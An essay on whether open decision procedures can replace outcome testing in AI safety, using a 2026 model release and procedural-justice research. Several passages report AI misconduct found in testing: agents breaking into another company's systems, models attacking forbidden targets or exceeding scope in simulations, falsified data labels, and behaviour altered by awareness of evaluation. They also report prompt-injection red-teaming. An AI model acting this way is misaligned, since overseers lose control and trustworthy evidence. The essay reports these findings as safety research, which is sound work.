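# Can an Open Decision Process Stand In for Checking Results in AI Safety?

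## Process, outcome and legitimacy in a decision to release a model

Procedural transparency in AI safety means disclosing who made a decision about a model, under what rules, on what evidence and over what objections. Developers of the most capable systems now publish a good deal of this material, mostly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A system card reports tests and safeguards when a model comes out. California law requires large developers to publish a framework, and OpenAI (2026) has issued a separate document that matches its practices to that law and to the European Union's code of practice.

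Outcome verification, by contrast, means checking, by test or observation, whether a system or safeguard is as safe as its developer claimed. Evidence transparency falls somewhere between the two. It means disclosing the data behind a conclusion in enough detail for outsiders to draw their own. The three are easy to confuse because a single document can contain them all. A recent release shows how they differ.

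### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, under rules it had written well before. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and has two thresholds. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found similar thresholds in nine.

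A company can disclose all of its rules at this stage, but nobody can yet verify that the thresholds are in the right place, since that depends on harms that no model has caused. Procedural transparency is better suited to checking whether the company later follows its own rules, a question that soon arose with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. Whether a partial pause satisfied that rule depends on what the company had specified by then, which a dated record of the decision would show.

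In the capability tests that came next, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 newer ones, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Company experts also watched, without steering, as Astra attacked a widely used browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some production defences, and after 12 more hours against the official release. Results were more mixed at Irregular, an outside security laboratory, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI took the more alarming reading and placed the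 model over the Critical threshold. Other researchers with access to Astra can rerun ExploitBench but not the browser attack, because OpenAI withheld the browser's name to protect systems that might still have the flaws.

Alignment tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Before Astra's release, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the episode, placing forbidden targets next to extremely hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in none. However, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own simulations, Astra went beyond its assigned scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.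 Its actions included simulated attacks on open-source software projects. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and the institute could not tell how far this had affected its behaviour. Even so, the outside test provided evidence about Astra's behaviour that no account of OpenAI's deliberations could have provided.

Fully describing a safeguard such as a filter helps people get past it, but testers can attack it without knowing its design. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, hid malicious instructions in material that the model reads while it works. The estimated success rate of these attacks over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can weigh these figures without knowing how the safeguards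 work.

OpenAI staff then set out the case in an internal Safeguards Report, which went to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections, and senior leadership makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI published a summary of the report and leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for release, but withheld details that might help attackers. Without helping attackers, a company could disclose who took part in such a meeting, what the panel recommended, who objected and what answer they got. Accurate minutes would show whether the panel addressed the evidence, but not whether it was right.

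OpenAI published the system card on release day and has changed it since. On 9 September it added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted. Neither change shows that the release was a mistake, but both came after leadership had signed off. By then users and attackers were also testing the model outside the laboratory, trying things that no tester had thought of.

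### Safe, fair and trusted

People who call a release "responsible" may mean that the result was safe, that the procedure was fair, or that the public was right to trust the company. A single outcome is weak evidence about the decision behind it, because a reckless release can do no harm by luck and a careful one can still go wrong. Procedural justice is the fairness of the way a decision is made, whatever its result. It includes, for example, whether the rules were consistent and whether the people affected could object. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief, which may be mistaken, that the decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they should defer to it.

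*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), a conceptual paper, distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy in the sense of actual justification. The legitimacy of an outcome depends on how it allocates opportunities and burdens, that of a procedure on whether the criteria are public and people can object, and that of a structure on who sets the system's aims and who has a voice. A company could publish every criterion it uses and still face the complaint that nobody outside the company helped choose them.

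People accept a result more readily when they think the procedure was fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. Trust in a decision to release a model can therefore rise or fall without any change in the model's safety. Some trusted releases are safe and others are not, and the same is true of distrusted releases.

In April 1955 the United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine to general acclaim. Most of the vaccine was safe, but some of the vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories contained live virus that paralysed well over a hundred people and killed ten. The safe and contaminated vaccines were licensed under the same procedure, and parents trusted both equally.

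The Boeing 737 MAX was unsafe, and people had good reason to distrust it after its second fatal crash, in March 2019. In the days that followed, Chinese and European regulators grounded it while the American regulator still considered it fit to fly.

OpenAI made a safe decision that still met with distrust when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, in late September 2026. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). Holding a model back removes the risk from its release, but not the risk from using it inside the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the choice but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it. Better test results would not answer this objection, because it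 is about who is entitled to decide.

### When a procedure can make a result right

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by how they relate to a just result. When two people want to share a cake equally, one can cut and the other choose first, which gives the cutter a good reason to cut evenly. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice because the standard for the right result does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it.

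A criminal trial also has an independent standard: the court should convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime. But no feasible set of rules guarantees that outcome. A trial is therefore an example of imperfect procedural justice, since a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

When gamblers freely enter a series of fair bets, no particular distribution of the money at the end is the correct one. Whatever distribution results is fair, because the bets were fair and the gamblers actually carried them out. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

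Judging a model's safety is like Rawls's example of a criminal trial, in which there is a correct answer but no procedure is sure to find it. Whether Astra will help someone disable a power grid, or break into a system by itself, is a fact about the model, its safeguards and the world. The Safety Advisory Group can be right or wrong about it, and the quality of its meeting does not change the answer. The legal scholar Morss disputes Rawls's example and argues that criminal justice is better seen as pure procedural justice, in which good procedure makes good law. Whatever its merits for courts, that view is hard to extend to a model release, because a sign-off permits the release without making the model any less dangerous, whereas a verdict at least changes the defendant's legal standing.

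Some parts of a release decision are closer to the fair bet. Even if everyone accepted the same estimate of the risk from Astra's hacking ability, someone would still have to decide who bears that risk and who bears the burden of reducing it. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work, and it opened the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Measurement can't determine how much inconvenience defenders should accept so that attackers get less help, or who should have access first. A fair hearing for the people affected helps make one answer the right one, so a public record showing that the hearing took place as promised is almost all the verification possible for such questions.

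An open process is not enough to make a release decision legitimate, though. As Ahn points out, a transparent process can still leave one group worse off over a long period, and the result then lacks legitimacy. People who agree to bear a risk also agree to it as it was described to them, so if the estimate was wrong, they never agreed to the risk they actually carry. An error in estimating the risk, which is the part of the decision that resembles a trial, therefore undermines the agreement to bear it, which is the part that resembles a bet.

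### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine has long had to judge quality when results are slow, noisy or hard to see. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed judging care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including its staff, equipment and organisation. Process is what clinicians do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. In the Astra release, the advisory group and the board committee are structure, and the tests and the review are process. The outcome is whether the safeguards hold and whether anyone comes to harm.

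Donabedian specified in 1988 that process can serve as a measure of quality only after someone has established that it makes good outcomes more likely. For example, the share of heart attack patients who promptly got aspirin became a sensible measure of care only after trials had shown that the treatment saves lives.

Astra's outside alignment tests show that a release process can include independent evaluation without yielding substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A checklist for good process would surely require such an evaluation, and Astra's release would meet that requirement because Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate the model. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness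 of being under evaluation in about half of the samples. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

### Three claims about an open process

The suggestion that an open decision process can stand in for checking results covers three claims, and they need different evidence.

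One claim is that openness can replace verification. On this view, nobody needs to run an available test, because outsiders can already learn enough from a well-documented review. For this to hold, Donabedian's link between process and outcome would have to be so strong that the quality of the visible process predicted safety and testing added little.

A more modest claim is that openness supplements verification. This holds if disclosure exposes some mistakes the tests miss, or makes reviewers more careful, and the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of disclosure.

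The remaining claim is that openness can substitute for verification where verification is impossible. No test can yet establish whether Astra respects limits in the real world as it does in simulations, which it may recognise as simulations. Without such a test, the alternatives to an open process are a closed process and a decision not to release the model. An open process might easily be better than a closed one and still be a poor reason to release.

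Evidence for one claim does not support the others. If researchers showed that reviewers catch more errors when they must publish their reasons, that would be a good reason for openness alongside testing, but not for skipping a test that someone could run.

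## Why people accept decisions made by fair procedures

Much of the case for an open decision process depends on the fair process effect, which officials in New Jersey encountered by accident in the 1980s. To shorten the queue for civil trials, they sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration, with verdicts that either side could reject. Cases then took longer to finish. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, explains why. Most of these claims would otherwise have been settled privately without a trial, but once arbitration was available, the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45% because litigants wanted a hearing. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or keeping costs down.

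### From control to standing

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the systematic study of people's preference for fair procedures in the 1970s. In 1975 they distinguished two kinds of control that a party to a dispute can have. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments, and decision control is influence over the result. People who bargain with each other keep both. In an adversarial trial, each side presents its own case, but a judge or jury decides. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, an official gathers the evidence and decides, so the parties have neither kind of control.

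Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various conflicts and compare ways of settling them. The descriptions avoided words such as "lawyer" or "judge". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was the fairest. Later researchers got similar answers in European countries with inquisitorial courts, which suggests that the Americans were not simply favouring what they knew. Thibaut and Walker thought people preferred the adversarial procedure because, when they can't decide their own case, they can at least improve their chances by presenting it well.

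Gerald Leventhal, a psychologist who studied how groups divide rewards, proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six criteria. It should:

- treat different people and occasions consistently
- keep out the decision-maker's self-interest and preconceptions
- use accurate information
- allow someone to correct mistakes
- represent the concerns of everyone affected
- fit the ethical values of the person judging it.

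According to Bobocel and Gosse in *Procedural Justice*, Leventhal's six criteria were largely speculative, but later studies supported them. They apply fairly well to a decision to release an AI model. A company that writes down its thresholds in advance is trying to be consistent, and a board committee that oversees executives can limit the influence of their self-interest. Accuracy matters most for safety, but it is the hardest of the six for outsiders to judge, because they learn very little about the quality of the evidence from reading that a panel reviewed it.

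Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal all assumed that people want fair procedures because they expect better results from them. In 1988 the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that this was only part of the explanation. People depend on groups that can also exploit or exclude them, so they look for signs of their standing in the group. An official who listens politely shows people that they matter to the group, whatever the decision. On this account, people care whether the procedure is neutral, whether the authority means well, and whether they are treated with respect. When Lind and colleagues surveyed people involved in injury lawsuits in three American counties, perceived dignity accounted for more of the variation in satisfaction with the outcome than the length or cost of the case did.

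If fair treatment matters as a sign of group membership, it should matter less to people who don't think of themselves as part of the group. Yuen Huo and colleagues found this pattern when they surveyed unionized workers about conflicts with their supervisors. Workers who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, except for those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. An AI company's decisions affect people all over the world who share no group with its executives, and a respectful process may well matter less to them.

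Tyler extended the argument to obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Earlier research had found a surprisingly weak link between punishment and compliance. Tyler proposed that people obey largely because they think the authorities are entitled to obedience, and that fair treatment builds this belief. He interviewed people in the Chicago area twice. Their first ratings of the police and courts predicted their later compliance better than their early compliance predicted their later ratings, as one would expect if fairness leads to obedience. The political scientist James Gibson objected that people instead see a procedure as fair because they already regard the institution as legitimate. MacCoun thinks causation almost certainly runs in both directions. If so, a company that people already trust would get some unearned credit for fair procedure.

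Lind and colleagues pooled data on litigants in federal courts in nine states, who could accept an arbitrator's award or go on to trial. The litigants' judgments of the procedure predicted this choice more strongly than the size of the award did, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians who had dealt with legal authorities and found that fair treatment predicted acceptance of the outcome with a coefficient of 0.32, against 0.09 for the fairness of the outcome itself. For actual compliance, the two coefficients were only 0.06 and 0.07, which Tyler and Huo attribute to authorities' ability to get compliance by force as well.

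### Being heard too late

In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say matters even when it can't change the decision. They gave students a work task and randomly assigned them to three conditions. Some students had no say in their workload. Others heard a demanding but tentative schedule, gave their views, and then got a schedule closer to what they had asked for. The rest heard that the demanding schedule was final and gave their views anyway, after which the experimenter repeated the original decision.

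Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, perhaps partly because they saw the schedule change. But those who spoke after it still rated the procedure fairer than students with no say did, and felt they had more control. Lind and colleagues warned that if people feel better about a procedure even after being told that their views will make no difference, they should be even easier to satisfy when the decision-maker hides this. A developer could invite comments on a safety framework it had no intention of changing, and doing so might well make it look fairer.

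Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake. In *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) argue instead that people value having a say because it makes them think they will get what they want. That would explain much of the appeal of a hearing before a decision, but it is harder to apply to the students who spoke after the decision was final, since they could no longer change it.

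### Procedure as a stand-in for an unknown result

People often can't tell whether a result was good for them. An employee who gets a 3% raise, for example, might feel differently about it after learning what everyone else got. In *How do I judge my outcome*, van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) varied whether participants had a say and whether they knew what another person had received. Having a say affected participants' judgments of their own outcome more when they did not know the other person's outcome than when they did.

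Lind and van den Bos developed these results into fairness heuristic theory. Social life requires people to give others power over them, so they want to know whether those others will abuse it. Information about either procedures or outcomes can help them judge this, and they use whichever they have. In related experiments, participants gave less weight to procedure when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, and when they learned the outcome before the procedure.

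An open safety process invites people to judge safety by the process instead of the results. In September 2026, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could judge for themselves whether GPT-6 Astra was safe to release, but outsiders could see that the company had thresholds, an advisory group and outside testers. If the theory is right, many people will have relied on what they knew about the process to make up for what they did not know about the model.

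Judging a result by the procedure behind it is reasonable if careful procedures usually lead to good results. But Donabedian wanted someone to establish that link first, and the participants in these experiments had no evidence of it. The experimenters had decided at random who would have a say, so having one was no evidence of whether a reward was fair, but participants still treated it as evidence.

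People rely on procedure less as they learn more about results. Maureen Ambrose and Russell Cropanzano followed university staff through decisions about promotion and tenure. Bobocel and Gosse report that the perceived fairness of the procedure influenced attitudes more than the fairness of the outcome did before the decision and soon after it, but a year later the outcome mattered more. An AI company might therefore get the most trust from its process around the time of a release, when outsiders know least about how the model behaves.

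Results also affect how people judge the procedure. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 89 samples, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that changing the outcome in an experiment affected people's ratings of the procedure more than changing the procedure affected their ratings of the outcome. After a year without visible accidents, people may think better of a company's safety review even if it missed something serious.

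### When the result is bad

Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 studies in 1996 and found that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad outcome. A good outcome likewise makes the most difference to people who think the procedure was unfair. Lind and colleagues later surveyed 996 workers who had lost their jobs. How employers had treated workers during the dismissal was a better predictor of who would file a claim than how much money the workers expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal by making sure workers felt they had been treated honestly and respectfully. A good record of how an AI developer reached a decision could similarly matter most after an accident.

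Trust in the authority seems to alter this pattern. In three studies, Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos found that people who trusted the authority reacted especially badly when both the procedure and the outcome were poor, but either a fair procedure or a good outcome could lessen that reaction. People who distrusted the authority reacted especially well when both were good, and much less well when only one was. If this carries over to AI, a company that the public distrusts can't expect a fair process to make people much more forgiving of a harmful release.

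Having a say can even leave people more resentful than if they had never had one. Robert Folger and colleagues described this "frustration effect" in 1979. It can occur when people get a poor outcome despite having had a say, and then learn that their peers also consider it unfair. The students who spoke too late in Lind's experiment had not heard their peers call the outcome unfair. The public response to a company's consultation may therefore depend a good deal on whether informed critics say afterwards that the company ignored them.

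Skitka has also shown that people care less about procedure when they have a strong moral conviction about the right result. She and David Houston asked people to evaluate verdicts in criminal cases. When the defendant's guilt was unclear, a proper trial made the verdict seem fairer. But when people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction was unfair even after a proper trial. In another study, people's moral beliefs predicted their acceptance of court and legislative decisions better than their views of the procedure did. MacCoun finds it puzzling that abstract convictions make people care less about procedure when litigants, who surely care about winning their own cases, still respond to fair process.

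One possible reason is that litigants seldom have independent proof of the right verdict. Skitka and Houston's participants did, so they did not need the procedure as a guide. Direct evidence about an AI model may have the same effect. Someone who has seen a model break out of a test environment is unlikely to be very reassured by the minutes of the release meeting. People who think nobody should build such systems may not be interested in how the release was decided.

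### The false consciousness objection

Some scholars find the fair process effect alarming. If people care so much about how an authority treats them, the authority can offer courtesy and a hearing in place of a fair result, which usually requires giving up more. Critics describe this as false consciousness, a Marxist term for the idea that institutions keep people ignorant of how badly the system serves them. Ronald Cohen made this argument about workplaces in 1985, noting that employers and employees have conflicting interests and that an employer can use limited participation to win loyalty without giving up anything important.

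MacCoun describes a settlement conference that a fellow researcher attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the plaintiff would refuse them because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, hoping that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions.

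One reply to the objection is that scholars who accuse people of false consciousness are claiming to understand those people's lives better than the people themselves do. Tyler has answered that he studies when people defer to authority and takes no position on whether they should. This is a fair defence of the research, but it does not reduce the danger. The union members who felt least part of American society were also the least moved by fair procedure, which is some evidence that the people with the most reason to object are not especially easy to pacify. Many of the strongest findings also come from disputes between ordinary citizens, where the result does little to support anyone's power.

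It is also hard to say what people want from a procedure. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people prefer the procedure that seems likely to get them the best result, but afterwards they judge it by how they were treated. A critic could say that people who lost are making the best of it. Tyler and colleagues think that people at first overestimate how self-interested they are, then learn from experience what they care about.

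MacCoun proposes testing whether the features that people take as signs of a fair procedure affect the decision, and whether people's beliefs about the outcomes are true. This works particularly well for AI safety, because a critic can show that a company's safety process has misled the public about a model just by comparing what people believe the model will do with what it does. By contrast, a critic needs some view about what justice requires to show that a court system serves poor defendants badly.

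### Does disclosure win acceptance?

Most of this research concerns having a say or being treated with respect, whereas AI developers mainly offer disclosure. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues tested disclosure more directly in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), using written scenarios about decisions in schools. Transparency could make people more accepting of the procedure, but decision-makers could usually gain as much acceptance by meeting behind closed doors and then carefully justifying the result. Open meetings increased acceptance more only when the participants came close to an ideal of reasoned deliberation.

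In another experiment published the same year, de Fine Licht found that transparency had a less positive effect on perceived legitimacy when a decision involved trade-offs with human life and well-being than when it concerned culture and leisure. Many people find it offensive to weigh lives against money, so they may not think better of officials they see doing it. A company that explained how large a risk of mass casualties it was willing to accept would face a severe version of this problem.

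These results matter for system cards, which are largely justifications that companies write after making their decisions. If people accept a decision about as readily after reading such a document as after an open meeting, a company that mainly wants acceptance has little reason to publish its own staff's objections. It may even have a reason to withhold them, since Abiri (2026) warns in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that disclosure can lower trust when it exposes problems without showing any way to fix them. But outsiders need to know about those problems to judge whether a model is safe.

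### Whether procedure has worth of its own

Many people would say a fair procedure is worth having even if it never improves a decision. Suppose two companies use equally accurate systems to reject job applicants, but only one gives reasons and allows appeals. An applicant could sensibly prefer that company, believing that people deserve an answer from those with power over them. Finding that appeals rarely change anything would not refute this belief, because it is about respect.

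Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, studied this question among 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether the system offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit. If people want an appeal only to correct errors, they should want it more when errors are common.

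In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants were on average 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an appeal, and this effect stayed much the same as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of less than five points as negligible, and the changes in the effects of the appeal, the human option and the audit all met that standard.

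| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
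| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Human involvement had an advantage over AI alone of about 29 points at the two lower error rates and 24 points at the highest. If anything, people valued it slightly less when the system made more mistakes.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that people value procedure only for the errors it corrects, but it does not prove that they value it for its own sake. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes. They may also have taken the option to appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate, in which case they were again using procedure to guess at results. The choices were hypothetical, and the appeals required no time or effort from anyone.

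The low value people placed on the audit matters for AI safety because, of the procedural features on offer, the audit comes closest to outcome verification. An auditor examines the system's results across many applicants. But an audit gives a rejected applicant nothing to use, and it added less than half as much appeal as the right to a second look. Companies that followed public preferences would probably fund second looks before audits.

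Abiri makes a broader case for procedure, arguing that good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy. Social media companies made it much easier to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Abiri therefore wants regulators to pursue legitimacy as well as safety. Under this proposal, institutions that the public already recognises as authoritative would make the important rules for AI and explain them in familiar forms. People could also challenge decisions and get an impartial review.

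A company can't meet these demands just by improving its paperwork. Abiri uses the term "legitimacy-washing" for rules that constrain nobody and consultations in which nobody has real influence. However, Abiri also cites a study in which legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents in China see government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. Voice, neutrality and respect had a larger effect.

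Abiri is right that a safe system can still lack authority. That is a good reason to explain decisions to people and give them a way to object, even when this won't make a model safer. But people can believe that a company is acting rightfully while its model is dangerous. Abiri accepts that legal procedure is no substitute for safety, so the argument supports using an open process in addition to testing.

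### What the researchers measured

In nearly all of these studies, researchers asked people how fair a procedure was, how satisfied they felt, or whether they accepted the result. Some recorded behaviour, such as taking an arbitrator's award or filing a claim. Researchers could collect all of this data without knowing whether the decision was right. According to MacCoun, scholars now largely reserve the term "procedural justice" for research on people who receive decisions, and treat the effects of procedure on decision-makers as a separate subject.

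Thibaut and Walker examined how procedures affect the evidence that reaches a decision-maker. They gave participants a fixed pool of facts about a dispute and compared it with the facts presented at the hearing. The selection presented was more biased when each side had its own representative than when a neutral third party gathered the facts. In 1978 they concluded that inquisitorial procedures are best for disputes about the truth, and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest.

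MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly, and a decision to release an AI model involves both kinds of dispute. Thibaut and Walker's results are still a warning about how to estimate the danger, because the procedure that most people considered fairest also gave the decision-maker a more distorted view of the facts.

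## How being watched changes what decision-makers say and do

To make an AI model safer, and not just easier to accept, openness has to affect the people who test the model, review the evidence and sign off on the release. They may behave differently if they know outsiders will read what they say.

Some effects of being watched may be good. Reviewers who expect readers may prepare more thoroughly, and those readers may spot a mistake or know something the reviewers didn't. With a record, executives also can't later claim that nobody warned them. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers left the conference call with NASA, talked among themselves and came back with the opposite advice. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about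 the original objection, and seven astronauts died.

But an audience can also make people cautious about the wrong things. They may go along with the majority, write minutes mainly to protect themselves, or settle the matter before the official meeting, as the booster company's managers did, and use the meeting to announce the decision. Economists call the extra care "discipline" and the reluctance to stand out "conformity". Which effect is stronger depends partly on what the audience can see.

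### Seeing the decision but not the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who chooses between two actions after getting a private, imperfect clue about which one is right. Good experts get more reliable clues than poor ones. Neither the expert nor the employer knows which kind the expert is, and the expert cares only about being thought good. If the employer sees the consequences of the action, the expert has a reason to try to be right. If the employer also sees the action itself, the expert may ignore the clue and do whatever a good expert would be most likely to do.

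In one of Prat's examples, a boom and a slump are equally likely. Good experts always recognise a boom but can only guess in a slump, and poor experts always guess. If the employer sees both the forecast and the outcome, every expert forecasts a boom, and they are right half the time. They do this because experts look average in a slump whatever they forecast, while in a boom those who forecast it look better than average and those who forecast a slump are shown to be poor. If the employer learns only whether the forecast was right, experts do best by forecasting what their evidence suggests, and they are right five times in eight.

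Disclosure can be better than concealment. If good experts mistook no more than a quarter of slumps for booms, they would forecast honestly even under full disclosure, and the employer would learn more about them. Disclosure does harm when one forecast makes an expert look much better than the other does.

Safety reviewers can face a stronger version of this problem, because outsiders may see their verdict long before any result. Suppose that half of all reviewers are able and always right, that the other half are poor and decide no better than a coin toss, and that 90% of models are safe. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 reviews if every reviewer gave an honest judgment.

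| Verdict and result | Able reviewers | Poor reviewers | Chance that the reviewer is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", result unknown | 450 | 250 | 64% |
| "Unsafe", result unknown | 50 | 250 | 17% |
| "Safe", and the model is safe | 450 | 225 | 67% |
| "Safe", but the model is dangerous | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| "Unsafe", and the model is dangerous | 50 | 25 | 67% |
| "Unsafe", but the model is safe | 0 | 225 | 0% |

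Most objections come from poor reviewers, because they object half the time, while able reviewers object only when there is a real danger, which is rare. Outsiders will therefore put the chance that a reviewer is able at 17% if the reviewer reports danger and 64% if the reviewer says "safe". A reviewer who sees signs of danger but cares only about their reputation will say "safe". Every other reviewer has the same incentive, so the objections stop and all 100 dangerous models pass review.

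Outsiders who understand this will learn nothing from a verdict of "safe" and will go back to thinking that each reviewer has a 50% chance of being competent. But if they would still take a rare objection as a sign of incompetence, no reviewer will want to object.

Checking the results helps, but in this example reviewers who are unsure of their own ability will still keep quiet. An objector whose warning proves correct has a 67% chance of being able. However, only 75 of the 300 honest objections concern dangerous models, so a reviewer who sees signs of danger should think there is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. Objecting then brings an expected reputation of 17% (a quarter of 67%), while saying "safe" brings 50% (three quarters of 67%). Reviewers who know they are able will object, because they can be certain that the result will prove them right. Unsure reviewers would also object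 if more than a quarter of all models were dangerous.

Prat rules out this case by assuming that the expert's clue is more likely to be right than wrong, whichever way it points. But the case matters for AI safety, because a 25% chance of danger is a good reason to stop a release if missing a danger is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Reviewers who want to be right as often as possible will let through models that the public would want them to stop. They have even less reason to object if their objection would block the release, because no one would then find out whether the model would have done harm.

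The example relies on strong assumptions. Real reviewers also care about preventing disasters, and many would object even if it somewhat hurt their reputation. The example also assumes that outsiders know how common danger and ability are, and that they admire accuracy. A reviewer who is famous for finding faults might gain from objecting too often. In some economic models, experts who know how good they are exaggerate their disagreement to look confident. Prat reports that experts conform less when they know something about their own ability, but the main results still hold.

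Prat also shows that an organisation can reveal more about an action without encouraging conformity when people are more likely to see the action's consequences. Organisations should therefore avoid revealing an action before people can see its consequences. Even in Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

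### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, provided a natural experiment on the effects of publicity. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts. Although he had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new meetings.

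Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether publicity discouraged dissent at the Fed. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members responded before a formal vote. In responses from 1989 to 1997, members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions. Their votes did not change, which is what we would expect if publicity caused the change in discussion, because the Fed had always published the votes. The votes also understated disagreement. Meade (2005) put the official dissent rate at 7.5%, while members disagreed about the short-term interest rate around 30% of the time in discussion.

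Less dissent might be acceptable if members also did more work. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects, using software to sort members' statements by topic. After 1993, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion and used 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have been reading out prepared remarks instead of arguing. Some of the change could have other causes, since the economy was changing and the Fed had begun to edit the transcripts lightly.

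To isolate the effect of reputation, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans, who had less to prove. Each meeting began with a discussion of the economy, for which members could prepare. In that discussion, publicity led newer members to use more numbers and cover a wider range of topics, relative to veterans. In the policy discussion that followed, where members had to react to Greenspan's proposal, it led newer members to ask fewer questions, keep to a narrower range of topics and become less likely to dissent.

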